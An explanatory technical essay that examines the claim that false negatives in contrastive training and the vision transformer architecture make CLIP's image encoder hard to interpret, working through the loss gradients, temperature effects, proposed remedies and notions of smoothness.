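# Why CLIP's image encoder is hard to interpret: false negatives, non-smooth embeddings and the vision transformer

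## How CLIP works and what it means to interpret its image encoder

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other network does the same for text. The two networks learn to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, so you can check how well a text fits an image by comparing their embeddings. The image encoder has since become a common part of larger systems that describe images or answer questions about them.

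CLIP is also hard to explain. Researchers who want to know which part of a photograph made CLIP match it with the word "dog" often get a map that looks like random noise, or one that highlights the lawn but not the dog. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) attribute this difficulty to the way CLIP learns and the architecture of its image encoder. To judge their account, one needs to know how both work and what would count as a good explanation of such a network.

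### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They collected the pairs using 500,000 search queries, built mainly from words and phrases common in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to write each image's caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler network that predicted the caption's words regardless of order learned to recognise object classes three times faster. Learning was another four times faster when the network only had to match each image with its caption.

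Training runs in batches of $N$ pairs. Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *DiffCLIP*, a later variant of the model, write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length one. The product $u_i^\top v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing it by a number $\tau$, the temperature, gives a score for every image with every caption:

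$$S_{ij} = \frac{u_i^\top v_j}{\tau}$$

The contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, rests on two probabilities for each pair $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{S_{ik}}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{S_{ki}}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log p_i + \log q_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ among the $N$ captions in the batch, and $q_i$ is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$ among the $N$ images. The loss is called symmetric because it averages the image-to-text and text-to-image directions. It approaches zero as matched pairs score far higher than mismatched ones.

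The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the scores separate. Radford and colleagues made it a learned parameter, starting at 0.07, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, which keeps the temperature from falling below 0.01. A caption whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the weight in the sum at a temperature of 0.07, and about 22,000 times the weight at 0.01.

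CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image has one caption that counts as correct and 32,767 that count as wrong. The loss does not check whether a "wrong" caption also describes the image. If two photographs in a batch show a dog on a beach, the caption of each will probably fit the other, but the loss still pushes each image away from the other's caption. Such an image-caption pair is called a false negative. The loss also has no term that refers to an object's location, so the training signal concerns only the image as a whole.

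Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories without having been given labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each category name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", computes the text embeddings, and picks the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with that of the image. The wording can affect accuracy. A bare "crane" could be a bird or a machine, and captions on the internet are seldom a single word. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, by using the sentence instead of the bare name, and another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 different sentences. Their best model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

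The same encoder can also provide visual input to a language model. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, in which a small two-layer network converts the output of a CLIP image encoder into input for the language model Vicuna. CLIP now has many competitors for this role. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 70 vision encoders by attaching each to three language models. They trained the connecting network and the language model but left the encoder unchanged. Any information the encoder discards is then unavailable to the rest of the system, which is a practical reason to learn what the encoder responds to.

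### Inside the vision transformer

CLIP is more a training method than a single network. The original release covered eight image encoders: five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three vision transformers (ViTs). The best was a ViT, and the first of the two causes Gong and colleagues name concerns this architecture.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which treats an image as a sequence of square patches, like words in a sentence. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. To turn each patch into a patch token, the network maps its pixels linearly to a vector and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also adds a class token to the sequence, a learned vector that corresponds to no patch and is used to gather information from the whole image. In names such as ViT-B/16,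 the letter gives the size of the network (B for Base, with 12 layers, and L for Large, with 24) and the number gives the patch width in pixels.

Each layer updates all the tokens in two steps. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write $Z^{l}$ for the full set of tokens after layer $l$ and, leaving out a normalisation step, give the update as

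$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value flows into the first. Several such exchanges, the attention heads, run side by side in each layer. The MLP is a small network that then processes each token by itself. After the last layer $L$, a learned matrix $P$ projects the class token, and only the class token, into the space that images share with texts:

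$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^{L}]_{\text{class}}$$

Scaled to length one, this is the $u_i$ of the loss.

A convolutional network builds up its representation of an image from neighbouring pixels, layer by layer. In a ViT, any patch can draw on any other from the first layer, so a patch token deep in the network may not describe its own patch. The patch tokens output by the last layer are also unused, because the loss depends only on the class token. Many explanation methods nevertheless treat patch tokens as if they were class tokens. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) points out that this is not guaranteed to work.

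### Pixels and concepts

Work on explaining vision networks falls roughly into two families. Saliency methods credit parts of the input: they produce a picture, the saliency map, that shows how much each pixel or region mattered to a given output. The plainest is the simple gradient. For CLIP the output is usually the similarity between an image $x$ and a fixed text with embedding $v$, and the map consists of the derivatives

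$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\; u(x)^\top v$$

one for every pixel value $x_p$. A large derivative means that a tiny change to that pixel would noticeably raise or lower the similarity. This is a narrow sense of "mattered". If the similarity rises and falls many times within a small range of pixel values, its slope at one exact point is a poor guide to what a visible change would do, and the map can look random even though the network recognises the object without trouble. Grad-CAM, the other basic method that Gong and colleagues use, takes its gradients at a late layer and gives a coarser map. In their examples the simple gradient of the original CLIP shows no meaningful pattern and hardly changes when the text changes. Grad-CAM does better but still picks up a good deal of background.

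Gandelsman and colleagues note that even a perfect saliency map cannot show the influence of properties that have no location of their own, such as an object's size or shape.

Concept analysis tries to find out what a neuron, or a direction in the embedding space, stands for. Gong and colleagues use a version of one such method, CLIP-Dissect. They run a varied collection of images through the encoder and record how strongly a given neuron responds to each. Then they use a CLIP model to score how well each of the 20,000 most common English words fits each image. They label the neuron with the word whose scores best match its responses across the collection, and use the closeness of the match to measure how well the neuron detects a concept. Gandelsman and colleagues label directions instead of neurons. For one attention head of a large CLIP model, the descriptions that accounted for most of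 the variation in its output included "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", so they interpreted it as a head for shapes.

CLIP can be hard to interpret with one family of explanations but not with the other. An encoder could have neurons that follow nameable concepts closely and still give noisy gradient maps, because a neuron's label depends on its responses to whole images, while a gradient depends on the effect of tiny changes to a single image.

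### Looking right, finding the object, being faithful

One way to judge a saliency map is by whether it looks right to people, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Gong and colleagues judge plausibility when they print maps side by side and compare them by eye, and their small user study measures it too. In that study, 20 people saw photographs, each with four Grad-CAM maps for four unnamed categories, and chose the map they thought belonged to the correct category. They often chose the sparsest map, a preference that would favour a clean picture however the network had reached its answer.

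A stricter test is the pointing game. Someone outlines the object in each image, such as a dog, in advance, and the test counts how often the highest point of the map falls inside the outline. Gong and colleagues ran it on 12,419 outlined images from 919 ImageNet categories. The score doesn't depend on a viewer's taste, but the outline shows where the dog is, not which parts of the photograph the network used. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which studies models that explain their answers in words, makes a similar distinction between the correct reasons for an answer and the model's actual reasons for giving it.

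Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Faithfulness can conflict with both of the other standards. Gandelsman and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. When they removed the attention heads they had linked to the background, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 48% to 73%. The intact encoder had evidently been relying on the background. A faithful map would have to mark some of the water or woods, which would lose it points in the pointing game.

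Faithfulness still has no agreed ground truth to test against. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until that ground truth is settled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes a range of indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Gong and colleagues use one known as ROAR (remove and retrain). They delete the pixels that a map ranks highest, retrain a network on the altered images, and measure how far its accuracy drops. A steep drop means that the map had marked pixels useful for telling the categories apart. But the retrained network has learned from different images, so the test does not directly show that the original encoder used those pixels.

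### The two-cause claim

Gong and colleagues explain CLIP's poor interpretability in one sentence of their introduction. They write that it can be "partly attributed to the inherent nature of ViT" and "partly to the non-smoothness induced by false negatives during the contrastive training". They cite one earlier paper for the first cause and two for the second. The maps and neuron counts they present next show that CLIP is hard to interpret, but don't show what causes this.

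The claim is modest as worded, because "partly" leaves room for other causes and does not specify how much each contributes. It is also vague, because "non-smoothness" could mean that the embedding changes abruptly when a few pixels change slightly, or that images with similar meanings end up far apart. False negatives bear most directly on distances between similar images, whereas gradient maps depend on what happens when pixels change, and the sentence does not connect the two. Later in the paper, Gong and colleagues drop the hedge. When further training makes the encoder's neurons follow concepts more closely, they attribute the improvement to a reduction in the non-smoothness that false negatives had caused.

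Gong and colleagues do not test the two causes separately. That would require changing the number of false negatives in training while keeping the architecture fixed, then changing the architecture while keeping the training fixed. The closest they come to the second comparison is with simple gradient maps from three CLIP encoders, a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a ViT-L. They observe that the maps get harder to understand as the network becomes larger and more complex. But the encoders differ in size as well as architecture, each is given different photographs, and the maps are compared by eye.

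The paper has no such comparison for false negatives. It does include a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's category labels instead of captions, and therefore without false negatives of CLIP's kind. Gong and colleagues' proposed remedy for CLIP, adversarial fine-tuning (further training that keeps the embedding stable under small changes to the pixels), also made that network's saliency maps much sparser and cleaner. Since the remedy can work even when there are no mismatched captions, its success on CLIP is weak evidence that false negatives were the cause.

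## How false negatives arise and what the loss does with them

CLIP's training is bound to produce false negatives, whatever effect they have on its explanations. The labels for a batch form a table with a row for each image and a column for each caption. Each cell is one if the caption is the image's own and zero otherwise. When the two photographs of a dog on a beach are in the same batch, each one's caption also fits the other, but both of those pairs are labelled zero. These zeros aren't labelling errors, since the table only records which caption came with which image.

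Many pairs are harder to classify as matches or mismatches. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) points out that a short statement like "no lung opacity" fits many chest X-rays, while a full report may disagree with another patient's X-ray on one finding and agree on the rest. The target for that report and X-ray should be between zero and one.

### How common they are

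A larger batch contains more false negatives, but the proportion stays about the same. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets* sampled 1,000 batches of X-rays and used an automatic labeller to count the images that fitted a given sentence without being paired with it. For "no lung opacity" there were 85 in a batch of 128 and 686 in a batch of 1,024, about 67% in both cases. For the rare finding "fracture" there were 2 and 17, just under 2%. A simulation in *Improving Contrastive Learning on Visually Homogeneous Mars Rover Images* (2022) showed the same pattern. In that simulation, the proportion depended on how varied the images were, and fell from 10% towards zero as the number of distinct kinds of content rose to 1,000.

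The number of false negatives in a batch still matters, because at a low temperature a single close match can dominate the loss for an image. Suppose one in 10,000 of the other captions fits a given photograph. A batch of 256 pairs has a 2.5% chance of containing such a caption. A batch of 32,768, the size CLIP used, has a 96% chance and contains about three on average.

The most careful count of false negatives in ordinary photographs is *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It used 1,332 captions and 1,261 images from the 5,000-image test set of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people wrote five captions for each image. Five matching models, including CLIP, each proposed the five best partners for every item. Crowd workers then judged 43,200 of the proposed pairs and accepted 21,995. With matches from an earlier dataset added, each caption fitted 8.5 images on average,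 compared with the one that COCO lists, and each image fitted 17.9 captions, compared with five. COCO's labels covered only 13.8% of the images that the workers matched to a caption, and 21.1% of the captions they matched to an image.

These figures could be too high or too low. The workers judged only pairs that a model had proposed, so other matches went uncounted, but the totals also include pairs they rated as only partly right. If the figures are accurate, 7.5 unlabelled matches among 4,999 other images is a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, a batch of 32,768 pairs like COCO's would contain about 49 false negatives for each caption.

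CLIP's own training data were more varied than COCO, so the rate was probably lower. Radford and colleagues included at most 20,000 pairs per search query. In randomly drawn batches, a pair from a query that reached this limit would share its batch with roughly 1.6 others from the same query on average, and only some of their images would fit each other's captions.

No human count like Chun's seems to exist for web data, and the newer figures are indirect. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) gives examples of false negatives among 15,000 random pairs from DFN-12M, a web dataset, but these don't establish a rate. Kim, Shim and Lee (2025), in *FALCON*, report that up to 60% of negatives can be false, but in batches that a training method deliberately fills with similar items and then filters badly. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust*,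 cite a figure of at least 3% for CC3M, a web dataset of about three million pairs, but it is for the opposite error, an image whose own caption does not fit it.

A larger batch can produce a better model despite containing more false negatives, because it also contains more true negatives. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026), a CLIP model trained on CC3M classified 9.2% of ImageNet images correctly with batches of 1,024, 9.8% with 2,048 and 10.4% with 4,096. At least over this range, the benefit of the extra true negatives outweighed the harm from the extra false ones.

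False negatives can still do considerable harm when they are rare. *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) compared ordinary contrastive training on images with a version that used category labels to exclude all false negatives. The performance gap was wider on datasets with more categories, where false negatives are rarer. However, the version with labels also learns which images belong together, so the gap does not measure the harm of false negatives alone.

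### The push on a single wrong caption

How hard does the loss push an image away from a caption that fits it? Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, answer this with a short calculation. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity $u_i^\top v_j$. The image-to-text part of the loss for image $i$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log P_{ii} = -\frac{s_{ii}}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

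where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to caption $j$. For a wrong caption $j$, only the logarithm of the sum contains $s_{ij}$. For the correct caption both terms contribute. The derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{P_{ij}}{\tau} \quad (j \neq i), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{1 - P_{ii}}{\tau}$$

Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers the similarity of every wrong pair and raises that of the correct one. Because the probabilities add up to one, the pull towards the correct caption is exactly as large as all the pushes together. The share of the total push that falls on caption $j$ is

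$$r_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The loss applies most of its push to the captions most similar to the image, known as hard negatives. Wang and Liu show that the loss relies on this. When they gave every negative the same push, accuracy on a standard set of small images fell from 83% to 75%. But a negative that actually describes the image tends to be among the most similar captions, so the loss also pushes hard on mislabelled captions.

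The weight the loss gives a false negative depends heavily on the temperature $\tau$. If an image in a batch of 32,768 pairs has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.28 with one other caption that also fits, and 0.15 with each of the remaining 32,766, the loss weights the false negative $e^{0.13/\tau}$ times as heavily as each ordinary negative.

| Temperature | Weight relative to one ordinary negative | Share of the total push |
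|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 442,000 | 93% |
| 0.011 | 156,000 | 83% |
| 0.018 | 1,650 | 5% |
| 0.050 | 13 | 0.04% |
| 0.070 | 6.4 | 0.02% |

(The second and third rows use the unrounded temperatures 1/92 and 1/57.) At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the false negative has far less weight than the tens of thousands of unrelated captions combined, but at 0.01 it outweighs them all together.

CLIP's temperature ended up at the dangerous end of this table. *Mind the Gap* (2022) gives its final value as 1/100, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) found exactly 0.01 in every CLIP model it examined. The temperature evidently fell until it reached the lower limit that Radford and colleagues had set to keep training stable. In models trained on less data, it stops slightly higher. The models in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), trained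 on 3 or 12 million pairs, finished between 0.011 and 0.018, which in the example is the difference between 83% and 5%. Results from small models may therefore understate what happens in the original CLIP.

In a real batch, similarities vary more than in this example, and some true negatives also score 0.28. Such a caption, such as one describing a wolf on the beach, would receive the same share of the push as the false negative, but in its case the push would be correct. The push also weakens quickly as the gap between the correct caption and the false negative grows. If training raises the similarity with the correct caption from 0.30 to 0.33 and leaves the rest alone, the derivative for the false negative drops from 11.8 to 0.7. At a temperature of 0.01, a fitting caption adds almost nothing to the loss once its similarity is 0.05 below that of the correct one, so the two need not end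 up far apart.

The direction of the push may matter more than its size. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, derive the gradient for the embedding itself, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial u_i} = -\frac{1 - P_{ii}}{\tau}\Big(v_i - \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}\, v_j\Big)$$

Training moves the image embedding towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of the others. In the example at a temperature of 0.01, one caption makes up 93% of that average. Whatever the two captions share, such as the dog and the beach, mostly cancels out, leaving the difference between them. The step therefore trains the encoder to represent details that tell the two dog photographs apart, and does little to make it represent what they have in common. Identical captions do little damage because they cancel almost completely, so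 the pressure comes from captions that are nearly the same. The formula alone doesn't show whether this pressure makes the embedding non-smooth.

### The uniformity-tolerance dilemma

A higher temperature would weaken the push on false negatives, but also on true negatives that the model needs to tell apart. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. Uniformity is how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere of unit vectors, and embeddings that crowd together are hard for a classifier to separate. Tolerance is the average similarity between images of the same category.

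Their experiments used only images. A matched pair was two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of one picture, and every other picture counted as a negative, even if it showed the same kind of object. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and then measured how well a linear classifier could sort the embeddings.

| Dataset | Temperature | Accuracy | Uniformity | Tolerance |
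|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 79.8% | 3.86 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 83.3% | 3.60 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 82.2% | 2.96 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 51.8% | 3.86 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 56.4% | 3.60 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 48.3% | 2.96 | 0.34 |

As the temperature rises, tolerance goes up, uniformity goes down, and accuracy peaks at an intermediate temperature of 0.2 or 0.3. This fits the idea that a low temperature breaks up groups of similar images. But Wang and Liu also tried a loss that ignores all but the most similar 8% of negatives. At a temperature of 1.0, it reached 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than any run in the table, with a tolerance of only 0.03. Their explanation is that similarities between different categories had also fallen. Low tolerance therefore doesn't prove that an embedding is damaged, since images in the same category can lie far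 apart by this measure and still be easy to classify.

These curves also can't tell us the ideal temperature for CLIP, because the effect of a temperature depends on the spread of the similarities, and two versions of one photograph can be much closer together than a photograph and a sentence. The direct evidence on CLIP is mixed. *A Practitioner's Guide* continued training finished CLIP models and found that raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced their zero-shot performance by 20%. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) raised it gradually from 0.01 to 0.05 during training and got better retrieval (finding the right image for a text). An increase may help a model that learns with it from the start but hurt one that has already settled at 0.01.

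### Changing the targets, the weights or the temperature

Researchers have proposed many remedies, and the derivative above shows what each one does. If you replace the ones and zeros in the label table by a target $y_{ij}$ between zero and one, with each row adding up to one, the derivative becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{P_{ij} - y_{ij}}{\tau}$$

The loss now pushes a caption away only while its probability is above the target, and pulls it closer if the probability falls below. How well this works depends on the targets. The simplest choice, label smoothing, takes a fixed amount such as 0.2 from the correct caption and spreads it equally over the others. In a batch of 32,768, each wrong caption then gets a target of about 0.000006. The false negative in the example has a probability of 0.12, so the loss still pushes it away almost as strongly as before.

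*SoftCLIP* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets the targets according to content. A separate network detects and names up to ten objects in each image. The more similar the objects in two images are, the higher the target for matching one image with the other's caption. The original labels keep 70% of the weight. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 17.4% to 24.2% after training on CC3M and from 36.0% to 43.2% on the larger CC12M. Fewer false negatives may explain only part of the improvement, because the object detector had learned from annotated images and so gave SoftCLIP information that plain CLIP lacks.

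Other methods keep the labels and give suspected false negatives less weight in the denominator. *Vision Language Pre-training by Contrastive Learning with Cross-Modal Similarity Regulation* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each negative's term by a weight that shrinks as the pair's similarity grows. At CLIP's temperature, a moderate reduction does little. With a tenth of its normal weight, the false negative in the example would still take 57% of the push. Dropping the term altogether is more effective. When Jiang and colleagues removed suspected false negatives in a pilot test while training ALBEF, another image-text model, the share of images for which it ranked the right caption first in a standard test rose from 91.0% to 92.1%.

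Removing false negatives requires knowing which negatives are false. *RzenEmbed* (2025), a retrieval model, drops any negative that is too similar to the correct match. *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) learns a separate threshold for every image and caption, and removes the small fraction of the whole dataset that lies above it. This has to wait until training is well under way, because similarities early in training are a poor guide to meaning. On CC3M, the average score over 38 tasks rose from 24.9 to 25.4 with one contrastive loss and from 24.8 to 25.4 with another, though retrieval got slightly worse with the second. In an image-only test, where category labels could be used to check the removed pairs, only 48% of them were false negatives.

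These gains of about half a point are a poor gauge of how much damage false negatives had been doing, because making the negatives harder gives a similar gain. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work* adds artificial negatives that resemble the correct match, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of models trained on CC3M from 10.4% to 11.0%. With too many of them, accuracy fell to 3%. Models of this size seem to benefit from a somewhat harder task as well as from a cleaner one.

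Kim and colleagues try to balance the two effects by choosing what goes into each batch. A small network sets how similar the next item should be to the last one, and learns from whether the resulting batch helps the model predict missing words in captions. Han and colleagues instead fine-tune a trained CLIP model with softer matches. They report better zero-shot results than a competing method that trains from scratch, but they also correct badly captioned images, so the gain can't be attributed to handling false negatives alone.

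An adaptive temperature needs no detector. Huang and colleagues set

$$\tau = \big[1 + \alpha\,(A - A_0)\big]\,\tau_0$$

where $A$ is the average similarity of the matched pairs in the batch, $A_0$ a starting level, $\tau_0$ the basic temperature and $\alpha$ a constant between zero and one. The temperature is low early on, when the model still has to learn coarse distinctions, and rises as matched pairs come together and the remaining hard negatives are more likely to be false. CLIP's learned temperature moved in the opposite direction. The drawback is that a higher temperature eases the push on the wolf as much as on the second dog.

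The sigmoid loss, used in the SigLIP family of models, changes the structure of the calculation. It treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. In the form given by Han and colleagues, with the sign written so that training minimises it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-m_{ij}\, s_{ij}/\tau}\right)$$

with $m_{ij} = 1$ for an image and its own caption and $-1$ for all other pairs. (SigLIP also adds a learned offset to the score.) There is no longer a sum over the batch in the denominator, so the push on one caption does not depend on how the others score, and a false negative can't take over a fixed budget. But its label is still $-1$, and the loss still pushes it away. Kim and colleagues report that their choice of batches also improves SigLIP-2, which suggests that false negatives remain a problem there.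 The similarity maps of such models are a separate matter, taken up further on.

### The one test of explanations

Gao, Jiang, Balmaseda, Kim and their colleagues test classification, retrieval and question answering, but not explanations. A model can improve on all three tasks without its saliency maps becoming any clearer. *SentZero* (2026), a method for chest X-rays, comes closer to addressing explanations. It leaves the false negatives in the loss but adds a term that pulls the most relevant image patches towards any sentence the image shares with another patient's report. This term gives the patches their own training signal, which CLIP's loss does not. If SentZero's saliency maps turned out better, however, the cause could be this signal rather than the treatment of false negatives.

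Ketabi, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging*, trained a network on 341 brain scans of children with tumours and the matching radiology reports, then fine-tuned it to classify the tumours. They evaluated its explanations by comparing its attention maps with outlines drawn by radiologists, using the Dice score, which is 0% for no overlap and 100% for a perfect match. On the slice with the largest section of tumour, their network scored 28.8%, while a network pretrained with ordinary contrastive learning scored 16.5%. On 99 scans from a later period, the scores were 27.9% and 4.3%.

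On its face this is the strongest evidence that treating false negatives improves explanations. The loss in the paper does not bear that reading out. It penalises a mismatched pair when its similarity exceeds a limit of

$$m_{ij} = 0.5\,(1 - \bar{S}_{ij})$$

where $\bar{S}_{ij}$ is larger the more the two patients' reports resemble each other. Ketabi and colleagues intend this to let similar patients stay close. But a larger $\bar{S}_{ij}$ lowers the limit, so the formula as printed pushes similar patients apart more strongly. The adjustment is also tiny. The $\bar{S}_{ij}$ for one patient add up to one over the 15 others in the batch, so even if one report were an exact copy and the other 14 had nothing in common with it, the limits would be 0.42 and 0.47. The code may differ from the printed formula. If it does not, the better maps probably come from something else, such as the limit itself,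 which spares every mismatched pair that is only moderately similar, whether or not it is a false negative.

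## Whether false negatives make the embedding non-smooth

False negatives can explain noisy gradient maps only if they make the embedding change erratically when pixels change slightly. "Non-smoothness" can also mean that images with similar meanings lie far apart, but a network can have either problem without the other. Evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for both.

### Smoothness over pixels and over meanings

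Input smoothness means that a small change in pixels causes only a small change in the embedding and its gradient. The usual measure for the embedding is the Lipschitz constant. *LipsFormer* (2023), which applies the idea to vision transformers, defines it as the smallest number $L$ such that two outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the difference between their inputs. A local version looks only at small changes $\delta$ to one image $x$:

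$$L_r(x) = \max_{0 < \|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|u(x+\delta) - u(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm. The gradient map for a text with embedding $v$, written $g(x) = \nabla_x\, u(x)^\top v$, therefore cannot be longer than $L_r(x)$. But a steep function can still have a steady gradient, so a second quantity is needed to capture how fast the map itself changes:

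$$B_r(x) = \max_{0 < \|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

If $B_r(x)$ is large, two images that look identical can have very different gradient maps. Suppose that the similarity depends on the brightness $t$ of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, as

$$s(t) = 0.25 + 0.1\,t + 0.001 \sin(1000\,t)$$

Turning the pixel from black to white raises the similarity by about 0.1, and the ripple never shifts it by more than 0.001. But the slope is $0.1 + \cos(1000\,t)$, which swings between $-0.9$ and $1.1$ and can change sign within one grey level out of 255. If every pixel has a ripple like this, the simple gradient mostly shows where each pixel's value falls on its ripple. A lack of input smoothness produces noisy maps in this way, but a perfectly smooth function can also give a map that looks like noise, as a linear function with random weights does.

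Semantic smoothness means that images with similar meanings lie close together. One way to measure it is to compare the average similarity of images in the same category with that of images in different categories:

$$M = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\big[u(x)^\top u(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}\big[u(x)^\top u(x')\big]$$

Wang and Liu call the first term tolerance. Subtracting the second term accounts for their finding that low tolerance is harmless when different categories are even further apart.

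$M$ doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes in pixels, and a low $M$ doesn't require a steep embedding. False negatives could therefore scatter dog photographs across the embedding space without making it sensitive to noise. A 224 by 224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. If two dog photographs differ by 0.3 in a typical number, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them is about 116. Two embeddings of length one can be at most 2 apart, so the encoder could place the two dogs on opposite sides of the sphere with an average slope of only 0.017. At that slope, changing every number by one grey level would move the embedding by less than 0.03.

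False negatives could still make the embedding rougher in less direct ways. If a batch contains two nearly identical frames with different captions, the loss pushes their embeddings apart even though the images are close in pixel space. The loss also trains the encoder to pick up details that distinguish an image from its closest negatives, and some of these may be faint textures that a little noise would disturb. Both mechanisms are plausible, but only measurements could show whether they matter in CLIP.

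### The two papers cited for the link

Both papers that Gong and colleagues cite for the link are about embeddings of sentences, and neither measures pixel gradients or interpretability.

In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) run each sentence through a language model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. The two embeddings form the matched pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives. They test the method by comparing the embeddings' similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. They argue that pushing negatives apart helps, because language models tend to crowd sentence embeddings into a narrow cone and the contrastive loss spreads them out more evenly.

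In *Smoothed Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Embedding*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) discuss false negatives as a possible reason that SimCSE gets worse when the batch grows beyond a certain size. They suspected that larger batches contain more sentences with nearly the same meaning. To check, they drew random batches of different sizes and averaged the four highest similarities among the negative pairs in each. This average rose with batch size, but the four highest values in a larger sample tend to be higher in any data, and they did not check whether the sentences in those pairs meant the same thing.

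Their remedy adds $K$ random vectors $n_k$ to the denominator of the loss as extra negatives. In the notation used here, with $s_{ij}$ now the similarity of two sentence embeddings $h_i$ and $h_j$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(n_k,\, h_i)/\tau}}$$

They used batches of 64 sentences, 192 random vectors and $\lambda = 1$. They call this smoothing because the random vectors fill the gaps between the limited number of real negatives. The random vectors smooth the distribution of negatives in the loss, which is different from both kinds of smoothness defined above.

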